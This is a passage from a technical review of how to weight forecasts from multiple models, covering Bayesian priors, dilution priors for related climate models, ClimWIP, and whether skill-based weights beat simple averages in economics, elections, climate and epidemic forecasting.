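An analyst can choose the concentration by deciding how much the weighted average should vary under the prior and then solving for $\alpha_0$. If the models' forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 °C and the analyst wants the weighted average to have a prior standard deviation of 0.5 °C, then $\alpha_0$ must be 3, or about 0.08 for each of 38 models. The same method works if the prior means come from past skill, except that $S^2$ is then the variance of the models' forecasts under the skill-based weights.

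### A practical sensitivity check

A forecaster who uses a prior over models can repeat the calculation with a few other priors. Equal priors for all models are the obvious starting point, but they need to be compared with priors that give each family of models equal probability. Hu (2026) warns in *Prior weight dilution in Bayesian model averaging for groundwater modeling* that uniform priors can give too much weight to models with similar structures and bias the consensus. If the first two river models share most of their code, giving each family equal probability would make the three models' priors 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

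A skill-based prior also needs testing at different strengths. Taking the square root of each model's prior weight halves the prior's strength, and squaring each weight doubles it, with the weights rescaled to sum to one in both cases. If the prior is an average of several experts' priors, the test should also include each expert's own prior, because the average hides their disagreement.

The last group contains the most extreme priors that a reasonable person might hold. If everyone agrees that each of the three river models deserves a prior of at least 0.1, the forecaster gives each model in turn a prior of 0.8 and leaves the other two at 0.1. These three calculations give the highest and lowest possible consensus, because the consensus is one weighted sum of the priors divided by another, and such a ratio always reaches its extremes at the corners of the permitted region. Seven models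 would need seven calculations instead of thousands. This method also works for the probability of an event, but not for the standard deviation, which can be largest between the corners.

| Choice | Priors | Consensus (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Chance of a rise above 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 8% |
| Equal for each family | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 13% |
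| Skill-based, half strength | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 4% |
| Skill-based | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 2% |
| Skill-based, double strength | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| Most on the first model | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2% |
| Most on the second model | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.17 | 4% |
| Most on the third model | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 2.86 | 1.68 | 29% |

Doubling the strength of the skill-based prior moves the consensus slightly below the range set by the corners, because it gives the third model a prior of only 0.02, which is below the minimum of 0.1. A forecaster who considers 0.02 reasonable should lower that minimum.

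For a prior over weight vectors, the forecaster can keep the mean weights fixed and vary the sum of the parameters, for example from 1 to the number of models and then to ten times that number. Grusdt and colleagues also require the forecaster to check that weighted averages drawn from the prior cover a realistic range, and to publish the projection from the prior alone alongside the final one. Comparing the two projections shows how much of any narrowing comes from the evidence.

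The published results should include the priors, the final weights, and the consensus and its spread under each alternative prior. They should also give the probability of the event that matters to the forecast's users, since it can change much more than the consensus. If the likelihoods are approximate, the same table should include results from a second approximation, as the reversal in Death Valley shows. It should also list each model's influence, $w_i(f_i-m)$, so readers can see which prior is worth debating.

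It also helps to work out how far a prior would have to change to alter a decision. Suppose the town puts up temporary barriers if the consensus reaches 2 m. Starting from equal priors, a forecaster would have to make the third model's prior twice as large as each of the others to reach that threshold, which someone who knows the models might well consider reasonable. With four times the evidence, that prior would have to be 128 times as large as each of the others.

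## How to weight models that share errors

A skill-based prior usually scores each model separately, so it does not reflect whether two models make the same mistakes. This matters when an ensemble contains a large family of related models. Suppose one model forecasts 2 and another, included nine times under different names, forecasts 3. The consensus is 2.9 with equal priors for each entry and 2.5 with equal priors for each family.

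The lone model may be outweighed even if it is more skillful. If its mean squared error is a quarter of the other model's, setting each entry's prior in inverse proportion to its error gives the lone model a weight of 0.31 and a consensus of 2.69. Applying the same rule once per family raises its weight to 0.8 and lowers the consensus to 2.2.

Climate science has this problem on a large scale because modelling centres share code. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, 2023) groups the models into 12 main families. One family, CCM, grew from 3 configurations in the third round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) to 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth, according to *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks’* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022).

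Researchers disagree about how to weight models that share errors. Some adjust the weights using a separate measure of each model's independence. Grusdt and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary if the analyst judges the weighted ensemble as a whole.

### What copying a model does to the weights

To test this, Grusdt and colleagues took two models and added copies of the second until the ensemble held ten of them. Each model predicted a global map of average surface air temperatures for 1980–2014. In one version, each model was perfect in one hemisphere and had random errors in the other. In another, both models had independent random errors everywhere. The last version used two real climate models with nearly equal mean squared errors, 1.30 and 1.34.

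Copies of the second model add no information, so they should not change the first model's weight. But when Grusdt and colleagues evaluated each model separately, the first model's weight fell to about $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of entries. With ten copies, the first model had a weight of about 0.09 and the copies shared the other 0.91. When they evaluated the weighted average as a whole, the first model's weight and the copies' combined weight stayed the same.

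The loss of accuracy can be large. In the version with opposite hemispheres, the random errors have a variance of 4, so equal weights give the average a mean squared error of about 1.0. Weights of 0.09 and 0.91 raise it to about 1.7, close to the 2.0 of either model alone.

Ensemble weighting works here because, as with near-identical ensemble members, the data determine only the copies' total weight, not how it is divided between them. With two copies, a posterior draw that gives one a high weight therefore gives the other a low weight. This negative correlation keeps their total nearly constant even though each copy's weight varies widely. Their average weights over many draws are equal, so a single draw that gives one copy 0.2 and the other 0 does not mean that the first is better.

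This works only if the data are informative, because the prior still favours the larger family. Grusdt and colleagues used a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to $1/N$, so with ten copies the first model's prior mean weight was also 0.09. The likelihood could overcome that prior because it treated the errors at every point on a global map as independent evidence.

A short record may not do the same. Suppose the first model and the family of copies each come closest to the outcome in five winters out of ten. If every entry starts with a parameter of 1, Bunn's method gives the first model a weight of (1 + 5)/(11 + 10) = 0.29. After a thousand winters in the same proportions, its weight would be 0.496. The forecaster can avoid the problem by starting the first model with a parameter of 1 and each copy with 0.1. The first model's weight is then 0.5 from the start.

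Stacking also scores the combined forecast, so duplicate models hardly affected it in Yao and colleagues' simulation. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) still advises against building a long list of weak, similar models, and recommends one larger model that includes them all as special cases.

### Splitting a family's prior among its members

A forecaster who uses a prior over models can give each family a share and then divide that share among its members. If family $g$ has share $F_g$ and model $i$ has skill weight $s_i$, the prior is

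$$P(M_i)=F_g\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\in g}s_j}$$

With equal shares and equal skill, the lone model in the opening example gets 0.5 and each of the nine copies gets 0.056.

Statisticians developed priors of this kind, called dilution priors, for choosing the variables in a regression, where near-duplicate variables produce many near-duplicate models. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) gives every cluster of correlated variables the same total prior and divides it evenly within the cluster. In *Dilution Priors* (2010), George suggests three other approaches: dividing the space of models into neighbourhoods, penalizing models with correlated variables, and using the distances between models. Steel describes how economists have used the penalty for correlated variables to give equal priors to theories of economic growth instead of to individual regressions.

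Splitting a family's share evenly can give a good model too little weight if the rest of the family is weak. If a family with a share of 0.5 contains one good version and eight weak ones, the good version gets a prior weight of only 0.056. Skill weights reduce this problem. If the weak versions each have four times the good one's mean squared error, inverse-error weights give the good version a third of the family's share, or 0.17.

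Small individual weights can also mislead someone who uses them to select models. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) notes that a variable with many copies has a low individual probability under a dilution prior. A rule that keeps only variables with a probability above one half may therefore discard it, even if the variable and its copies are important as a group.

In practice, models in the same family share only some of their errors, so giving each family equal total weight can overcorrect for the overlap. In the following example, nine models belong to one family and a tenth is unrelated to them. Every model's errors have a variance of 1, and the tenth model's errors are uncorrelated with the family's.

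| Correlation within the family | Best weight for the lone model | Error variance, equal weight per model | Error variance, equal weight per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Giving each family equal weight works better when the correlation exceeds about 0.36. Below that, the nine models contain enough separate information to justify giving them most of the weight. Soule and colleagues' common-correlation weights cannot reflect this difference.

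There is little evidence on how much these priors improve forecasts. Steel reports a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher in which a uniform prior and a dilution prior gave similar forecast accuracy but very different conclusions about which variables mattered. In climate science, Kuma found that weighting models by family reduced the difference in climate sensitivity between the fifth and sixth rounds of models. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research group, notes that this weighting also lowered the estimated sensitivity. Neither result shows that the weighted estimate is closer to the truth.

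### Multiplying performance by independence

A family tree based on code or institutions may not match how the models behave. Climate scientists can instead compare the models' output using ClimWIP, short for climate model weighting by independence and performance. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, give the weight as

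$$w_i\propto\frac{\exp(-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2)}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2)}$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$ and the observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. The numerator is larger for models that perform better. The denominator is roughly the number of times the model appears in the ensemble. It is 1 for a model unlike any other and 9 for each of nine identical copies. If all the entries in the opening example perform equally well, the consensus is again 2.5.

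In Bayesian terms, the numerator has the form of a likelihood with normal errors, and one over the denominator acts as a dilution prior. This prior depends only on the models' output, so using it does not count the observations twice.

The constant $\sigma_S$ determines how close two models must be to count as relatives. If it is very small, the method treats all the models as independent, and if it is very large, as copies of one another. In both cases all the denominators are equal, so the adjustment has no effect. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, set $\sigma_S$ using repeated runs of the same model, which differ only through natural variability.

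The other constant, $\sigma_D$, determines how sharply skill affects the weights. To choose it, Brunner and colleagues used the perfect model test, in which each model in turn is treated as the truth. They weighted the other models by how well each matched its output for 1980–2014, then checked whether its future warming fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projections. They chose the smallest $\sigma_D$ for which it did at least 80% of the time.

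A smaller value would concentrate the weight on so few models that the projections would be overconfident. For two models at distances of 0.4 and 0.6 from the observations, a value of 0.37 gives the closer model 4.3 times the weight of the other before the adjustment for independence, while a value of 0.57 gives it 1.9 times the weight.

Those two values come from Knutti and colleagues' study of Arctic sea ice, which shows how shared errors can distort the test. The test supported 0.37 with all the models included and 0.57 with only one model per institution. Using the larger value made the projected ranges about 20% wider. A model's relatives can predict it unusually well, but the real climate has no relatives in the ensemble, so including them makes strong weighting look safer than it is. Knutti and colleagues kept 0.37 as their standard value because 0.57 might be too cautious.

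Brunner and colleagues applied ClimWIP to 33 models from the sixth round of CMIP. To check the adjustment for independence, they added one run of an existing model to the ensemble as if it were a new model. For MIROC6, which has no close relatives, the original model's weight fell by almost half and no other weight changed. For MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which has several, the original's weight fell by only about 20%, and most of the other models that lost weight shared components with it.

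Grouping models by institution can also be misleading. MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L come from the same centre, but their output differs so much that the method treats them as independent. A prior that split one share between them would have penalized both. Conversely, the copy of MPI-ESM1-2-HR also reduced the weight of MRI-ESM2-0, which has no obvious connection to it.

To test the full method, Brunner and colleagues used 27 models from the previous round of CMIP as the truth, leaving out their direct successors. The median improvement in CRPS over equal weights was between 12% and 22%, depending on the period and emissions scenario. In about 15% of cases, the weights made the projections worse, by up to 25%. The largest improvements often came when the model used as the truth was far from the ensemble's average, which is probably less realistic.

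With real observations, the weights lowered projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 under very high emissions from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C. This change combines the effects of weighting for performance and for independence, so it does not show how much of the original estimate was due to duplicated models.

Two models can produce similar output because they share errors or because both are close to the truth. Suppose two models have unrelated errors and each is 0.2 from the observations. They are then about 0.28 apart, and with Brunner and colleagues' $\sigma_S$ of 0.54, the weighting divides each model's weight by 1.76. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it minor for their data, because the models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other. The problem could become more serious as models improve.

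### A prior that rewards diversity

Economic forecasters can measure how different the models are from their current forecasts alone. Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, define the diversity of model $k$ as its share of the squared differences between all $K$ forecasts:

$$d_k=\frac{\sum_i(f_k-f_i)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(f_i-f_j)^2}=\frac{1}{2K}+\frac{(f_k-\bar f)^2}{2\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}$$

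The second form shows that diversity depends on a forecast's squared distance from the simple average, $\bar f$. This method gives more weight to forecasts far from the average, whereas Su and colleagues' method gives them less.

Each model has a score $x_k$, and its weight is proportional to $e^{x_k}$. Before each new outcome, the prior for the score is

$$x_{k,t}=\theta_0+\theta_1x_{k,t-1}+\theta_2d_{k,t}+\text{noise}$$

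The coefficients can change over time but stay between −1 and 1. A particle filter estimates them by simulating many sets of scores and coefficients and favouring those whose combined forecasts come closest to the outcome.

In the opening example, the lone model has a diversity of 0.5 and each copy has 0.056. But if all the scores start equal, even the largest possible $\theta_2$ raises the lone model's weight only from 0.10 to 0.15 in one period. The effect can build up if $\theta_1$ is close to 1. Otherwise, this prior corrects for duplicates much less than a family prior or ClimWIP does.

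Luo and colleagues tested the method with five models on monthly forecasts of the real price of oil from 1992 to 2024, and with six models on quarterly forecasts of US inflation and economic growth from 1970 to 2009. The table gives root-mean-square errors. In the earlier method with changing weights, the scores drift at random and diversity has no role.

| Forecast | Equal weights | BMA, full sample | BMA, last 24 months | Changing weights | Changing weights with diversity |
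|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 1 month ahead | 2.235 | 2.235 | 2.145 | 1.507 | 1.337 |
| Oil, 3 months ahead | 4.371 | 4.734 | 4.224 | 3.404 | 3.032 |
| Oil, 6 months ahead | 6.413 | 6.412 | 6.271 | 5.218 | 4.682 |
| US inflation | 0.392 | 0.375 | 0.363 | 0.252 | 0.227 |
| US growth | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.628 | 0.619 |

For oil one month ahead, the diversity method's error was 40% lower than with either equal weights or full-sample BMA. For inflation it was 42% lower than with equal weights and 39% lower than with BMA, and for growth it was 28% lower than with either. Most of these gains came from letting the weights change. Adding diversity reduced the error by a further 10% to 11% for oil, 10% for inflation and 1% for growth, but made the CRPS for growth slightly worse.

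The comparison with equal weights and BMA may not be fair. In the published algorithm, the particle filter updates the weights using a period's outcome before it calculates the forecast for that period. If the software follows those steps, both methods with changing weights have already used the outcome they are supposed to predict. Luo and colleagues also chose the starting coefficients by searching for the lowest CRPS, apparently on the test data.

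A model can differ from the others simply by being wrong, so rewarding diversity can reward error. If three models forecast 2, 3 and 10, their diversities are 0.29, 0.22 and 0.50, so the last model gets the largest boost whether or not it is accurate. Luo and colleagues recognize this danger, but argue that diversity is only one influence on the weights, and that past outcomes determine how much it counts and reduce the weights of poor models. In their inflation forecasts, one model's error was about twice that of the others, and it received relatively low weights.

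The estimated coefficients weaken that answer. In the oil, inflation and growth data, $\theta_1$ became negative, which Luo and colleagues interpret as distrust of historical information. But a negative coefficient reverses the previous ranking, so a model with a low score in one period tends to start the next with a high score. A persistently poor model would lose weight only after the new outcome arrived, which is too late to help forecast that outcome.

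The answer is more convincing in a simulation with six imperfect models, where $\theta_1$ stayed positive. Without diversity, nearly all the weight went to the model with the lowest squared error. Including diversity gave the second-largest weight to the model with the best CRPS, and reduced the combined forecast's root-mean-square error by 2.4% and its CRPS by 10.6%.

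## Whether skill-based weights beat simple averages

A simple average has no weights to estimate, so a lucky or unlucky run in the verification record can't distort it. It needs no past forecasts, so it can include a new model immediately. Wang and colleagues report that research on single-number forecasts has unanimously found simple combinations hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series. The forecaster still has to choose which forecasts to average, as with BMA.

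### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often do better than estimated "optimal" weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the best possible weights can't do worse than equal weights, which are one of the options. Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute the puzzle to error in estimating weights from a limited record, in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues work out the size of that error's effect in *The forecast combination puzzle*.

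Suppose two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1.0 and 1.2. If the first forecast has weight $w$, the error variance of the combination is

$$1.0\,w^2+1.2\,(1-w)^2$$

If two models have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.2, and the better model gets weight $w$, the error variance of the combined forecast is $w^2 + 1.2(1-w)^2$. This is lowest when $w$ is 1.2/2.2 = 0.545, where the error variance is also 0.545. With equal weights it is 0.550. Even perfect knowledge of the two models' skill would therefore reduce the error variance by less than 1%.

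In practice the forecaster has only an estimate, $\hat w$. Suppose that estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that it is independent of the errors in the new forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$. The extra error variance is then

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(y_1-y_2)=0.01\times2.2=0.022$$

The total rises to 0.567, about 3% worse than the simple average. A record of 25 independent outcomes would give a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 for these two forecasts, so that value isn't unusually large.

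If the forecaster fits the models and the weights to the same data, the estimated weights and the forecasts are not independent. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combined forecast can then be biased even if the individual forecasts are unbiased.

They also ran a million simulations, each with a record of 30 observations. They used the true parameters of both forecasting models, so they had to estimate only the weights. The table gives the error variance of the combined forecast in three of their cases. The ratios in the first column follow from the simulation settings.

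| Ratio of the two forecasts' error variances | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring correlation | Estimated, with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 1.6 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 2.3 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts were equally good, weights that ignored the correlation between their errors barely raised the error variance, while estimating that correlation raised it by 4%. When one forecast was much better, both kinds of estimated weights reduced the error variance by about 15%. In that case, the better forecast alone would have had an error variance of 2.32, which is lower than the simple average's.

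When simple averages beat weighted ones, the margin can be very small. Smith and Wallis re-examined a well-known study by Stock and Watson and concluded that the simple average's advantage there had no practical significance.

### When estimated weights pay

For two forecasts, using any weight $w$ instead of the best weight $w^*$ adds $(w-w^*)^2D$ to the error variance, where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. Equal weights therefore cost $(\tfrac12-w^*)^2D$, and estimated weights cost $\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,D$ on average. The estimated weights win only if

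$$\mathrm{sd}(\hat w)<\left|w^*-\tfrac12\right|$$

In the example, the best weight is only 0.045 away from one half, so a standard deviation of 0.1 is more than twice the limit.

A longer record makes the estimate more precise. If the past outcomes are independent and the errors are normal, estimating the minimum-variance weights of two models from $n$ outcomes raises the error variance by a fraction of about $1/n$. This agrees with the 4% increase in the simulations, where each record provided 28 pairs of errors. The table shows how long a record must be before estimated weights can be expected to beat equal ones, for two forecasts with uncorrelated errors.

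| Ratio of error variances | Best weight for the better model | Extra error variance from equal weights | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.2% | 440 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 4% | 24 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 12.5% | 8 |

Forecasters need a longer record when they weight more models, because estimating the weights of $M$ models from $n$ past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about $(M-1)/n$ over the best possible weights. Suppose an ensemble has ten models with uncorrelated errors, five with a variance of 1 and five with 1.5. Equal weights again raise the expected squared error by 4%, but the forecaster now needs about 216 outcomes for estimated weights to match them, compared with 24 for two models.

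Ignoring the correlations reduces that number to about 43, because the loss from estimating weights based on inverse squared errors never exceeds about $2/n$, however many models there are. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the correlations. But near copies of one model then get too much combined weight.

Shared errors weaken the case for weighting in another way. In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) shows that an error common to all the forecasts leaves the minimum-variance weights unchanged but makes them matter less. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 2, and an unforeseeable shock adds the same error, with a variance of 4, to both. The better forecast's minimum-variance weight is still 0.67, but using equal weights instead now raises the error variance by only 1.8%, compared with 12.5% without the shock.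 Estimating the minimum-variance weights also takes 56 past outcomes instead of 8.

A forecaster can also choose weights between equal and estimated ones, for example by using a prior that favours equal weights. In the example with variances of 1.0 and 1.2, the best compromise moves only 17% of the way from one half to the estimated weight. Its error variance is 0.549, barely below the simple average's 0.550. When models differ this little, a well-chosen prior mainly prevents harm.

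### Elections and the economy

Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012) used their method to combine six models of presidential elections, which provide very short records. In *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) reanalysed and extended a published election study meant to demonstrate the method. They found that BMA's error was 33% higher than the simple average's. Graefe's earlier conference abstract, *Combining Forecasts*, put the figure at 31%.

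A loss of this kind is to be expected. With six models and the 13 elections behind the 2004 forecast, freely estimated weights would raise the error variance by roughly 5/13, or 38%, which raises the root-mean-square error by about 18%. This estimate is rough because BMA weights can't be negative and the approximation is poor for so few outcomes.

Graefe and colleagues also reviewed five earlier comparisons of BMA with the simple average in economic forecasting. The simple average was more accurate in four, and BMA's error was 5% higher on average. They conclude that forecasters should prefer simple averages unless there is strong evidence for different weights.

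Montgomery and colleagues published their revised method in the same issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They agree that BMA can give models the wrong weights when data are sparse. Their method guarantees each model a minimum weight, which moves BMA partway toward the simple average. They report that this improved BMA's forecasts, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because an improved BMA can still be less accurate than the simple average, the benchmark Graefe and colleagues want every new method tested against.

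According to *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016), the simple average should beat estimated weights when the combination includes many forecasts and the best weights are close to equal. PollyVote averages the forecasts within each of six methods, such as regression models, and then averages the six results. Like a family prior that ignores skill, this gives a method with twenty forecasts no more influence than one with two.

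Equal weights generally do better in surveys of economists too. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) tested many methods on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, including weights based on past performance and Bayesian shrinkage. Only a few methods beat the simple average for growth and unemployment. When a researcher tries many methods on one dataset, a few are likely to beat the average by chance.

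By contrast, the Bank of Canada's *The Accuracy of Short-Term Forecast Combinations* (2013) found that weighting models of real GDP by past performance tended to improve accuracy when their forecasts differed substantially. This is compatible with the other results, because weights have little effect on the consensus when the forecasts are close together. The models in a central bank's ensemble may also differ more in skill than the economists in a survey, who read the same news and each other's forecasts.

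### Seasonal climate forecasts

A test of one weighting method can't show whether another would have done better. DelSole, Yang and Tippett (2012), in *Is unequal weighting significantly better than equal weighting for multi-model forecasting?*, avoid this problem by testing, without first choosing a weighting method, whether unequal weights have significantly smaller errors than equal ones. They count both the simple average and weights of zero for every model, which mean that no model has any skill, as equal weights.

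In seasonal hindcasts from five models of the atmosphere and ocean, a statistical test could not reject equal weights across 75% of the globe for temperature and 90% of the land for precipitation.

Failing to reject equal weights doesn't prove that they are best, because seasonal hindcasts cover a few decades at most and the test can miss modest differences in skill. But if the differences are too small to detect in that record, a forecaster would also struggle to estimate useful weights from it. The temperature result still suggests that weighting helps in some places. The test rejected equal weights over 25% of the globe, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual 5% level. Chen and van den Dool found a similarly limited area of improvement in North America.

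El Niño forecasting is a more favourable case for skill-based weights. *Improving the CPC's ENSO Forecasts using Bayesian model averaging* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2019) combined three statistical models with CFSv2, a physical model of the atmosphere and ocean, all four run by the US Climate Prediction Center. The forecasts covered three-month average sea temperatures in the central tropical Pacific from 1982 to 2010, one to seven months ahead. The team used the EM algorithm to fit separate weights for each of the twelve overlapping seasons and each lead time, and left out two cases at a time for testing.

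BMA had a lower root-mean-square error than the simple average in about 67% of the combinations of season and lead time, but the differences were small. BMA's advantage was clearest in spring and summer. The simple average was better in the winter seasons, by no more than about 0.05 °C.

The pattern matches the models' skill. One month ahead, CFSv2 was the best model for the seasons from February–April to May–July and the worst for December–February. Its weight was about 0.7 to 0.8 for April–June at every lead time, and almost zero for midwinter forecasts one month ahead. A forecaster can learn a large difference in skill from the record when it returns in the same season every year.

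The 67% is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the 84 combinations use the same years and overlapping seasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights changed from season to season partly because the sample was small and some of the models' forecasts were highly correlated. They mention a prior that favours even weights, but their published formulas don't include one. The algorithm only starts from equal weights, which does little to prevent overfitting if it runs until the weights stop changing.

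### COVID-19 and influenza

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared "trained" combinations, which use the teams' past scores, with untrained ones in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They chose the methods by 3 May 2021, then tested them unchanged on new forecasts until March 2022.

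The hub used the weighted interval score (WIS), an approximation to the CRPS for forecasts that consist of a set of quantiles. Lower is better. For each team $i$, the hub calculated a relative score $r_i$ over the previous 12 weeks, scaled so that a forecast of no change scores 1. It kept the ten best teams and set

$$w_i\propto e^{-\theta r_i}$$

Each week, the researchers chose the $\theta$ that would have given the best combined forecasts over those 12 weeks. A value of zero gives equal weights. With $\theta$ at 5, three teams with relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights closely resemble a skill-based prior with a discount on the record, except that the hub used them directly, without updating them with a likelihood.

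The table shows how the trained weighted median compared with the equally weighted median.

| Test | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, while developing the methods | Better | Better |
| US, May 2021 to March 2022 | Better | Worse |
| Europe, May 2021 to March 2022 | Worse | Worse |

Ray and colleagues think the US results differ between deaths and cases because deaths are easier to forecast. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a good model can use them to predict changes in deaths, and a few teams forecast deaths well month after month. The trained combination gave those teams more weight and beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. Cases had no comparable early signal, and the teams with the best recent records had often just extended the latest trend, so training made the combination overshoot more at the peaks.

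*Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), an earlier update from the International Institute of Forecasters, found that training produced modest but consistent gains for deaths and unclear results for cases. These findings differed from the researchers' initial report. In November 2021, the hub adopted the trained method for deaths.

In Europe, about half the teams submitted forecasts for only a few countries, so often only a handful of the ten best-scoring teams had a forecast for a given country. Ray and colleagues suggest that using every team, or estimating weights for groups of countries covered by the same teams, might solve the problem, but they did not test this.

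Limiting the weights helped with US cases. In January 2022 the researchers recalculated past forecasts with a maximum weight for any one team. The best limits were near 0.2 or 0.3, while a limit of 0.1, which makes the ten weights equal, did not help with cases or deaths. The best combinations therefore used past performance both to choose the teams and to weight them, but with a limit on each weight. Since the researchers chose the limit after seeing the results, its benefit for later forecasts is less certain.

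*Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) tested a weighting method on forecasts of US hospital admissions from the 2023–24 season of FluSight, the influenza forecast hub. The method started with equal weights and updated them every week to improve the CRPS of the combined forecast. Among the four methods compared, it had the best overall score in 31 locations and the worst in three. The rankings don't measure the size of the gains, and all the results come from one flu season.

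A combination can also dilute an outstanding model. *Flusion* (2024) describes an influenza model with an average weighted interval score (lower is better) of 29.6, compared with 35.5 for FluSight's official ensemble and 35.6 for the best of the other models. A forecaster who knew this in advance would have given Flusion most of the weight, but the ranking was not known until the season's results came in.

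### Medians and trimmed means

A simple average is vulnerable to a single absurd forecast. If five models forecast 10, 12, 13, 15 and 100, their average is 30, which is far from all of them. Three simple alternatives limit the damage:

- The median is the middle forecast, here 13.
- A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme forecasts. Without the lowest and the highest, the average is 13.3.
- A winsorized mean moves the most extreme forecasts to the next value instead of dropping them. The average of 12, 12, 13, 15 and 15 is 13.4.

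Ray and colleagues found that the equally weighted mean and median of the teams' forecasts had similar scores in most weeks, but that outlying forecasts occasionally made the mean fail badly. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths, which officials soon redistributed to earlier dates, and the teams' forecasts for the state that week differed by several orders of magnitude. The hub had already switched to the median in July 2020. Ray and colleagues call the advantage of robust methods like the median their most consistent finding.

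Training the weights and taking a median both reduce the influence of absurd forecasts, so their benefits partly overlap. Among the trained combinations, the mean and the median differed less consistently, probably because the teams that produced absurd forecasts had already lost their weight. A forecaster can also use both methods, as the hub did with its weighted median. The weighted median is the lowest forecast at which the combined weight of that forecast and all lower ones reaches one half. If the five forecasts above have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the weighted median is 15, and the forecast of 100 has no more effect than a forecast of 16 would.

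The median does worse than the mean when there are no outliers. For a large number of forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors, its error variance is 57% higher than the mean's. This may explain why some of the studies that Wang and colleagues review favour the mean, some favour the median, and one found no significant difference. Trimmed and winsorized means did well in a study by Jose and Winkler, particularly when the forecasts varied widely.

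An extreme forecast is sometimes right. Cases can grow exponentially at the start of an epidemic wave, and occasionally only one or two teams predict this. A median won't reflect their forecasts, however good their records, unless the weights heavily favour them.

Trimming can also mean dropping models with poor records and averaging the rest equally. The Bank of Canada's *Forecasting with Many Models* uses a statistical test to decide which models' past forecasts were bad enough to drop, and finds significant gains in accuracy for US economic indicators. This is a cautious use of past skill, because it acts only on differences that are unlikely to be luck. Wang and colleagues describe a similar two-step method by Diebold and Shin, which sets some weights to zero and then pulls the rest toward equality.

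### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have not settled the disagreement, but most of their results fit the conditions above. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two standard families of time-series models and compared it with their simple average on a large public archive of forecasting problems. The network beat the simple average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Yet it outperformed the best methods in the archive's existing benchmark in many of the tests, so even a good method for learning weights may not clearly beat equal weights.

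*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) is a counterexample. It combined a seasonal forecast with a subseasonal one, which covers the next few weeks, to predict when a weather event would occur. Equal weights did worse than most of the other combinations, both in simulations and with real data. Estimated weights should do well here because a mixture of two forecasts has only one weight to estimate, and forecasts for different ranges are likely to differ in skill.

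Su and colleagues' weights, which were based on teams' past records, fit the same pattern. They usually beat the simple average when the same teams forecast everything and usually did worse when the set of teams kept changing.

A useful test of skill-based weights needs more benchmarks than a simple average. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) compares its weighting method with an unweighted ensemble, an ensemble weighted by the inverse of each model's weighted interval score (WIS), and a forecast of no change. If an elaborate method beats the unweighted ensemble but not the inverse-WIS ensemble, a simple rule based on past skill would have been enough.

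### Point accuracy and calibration

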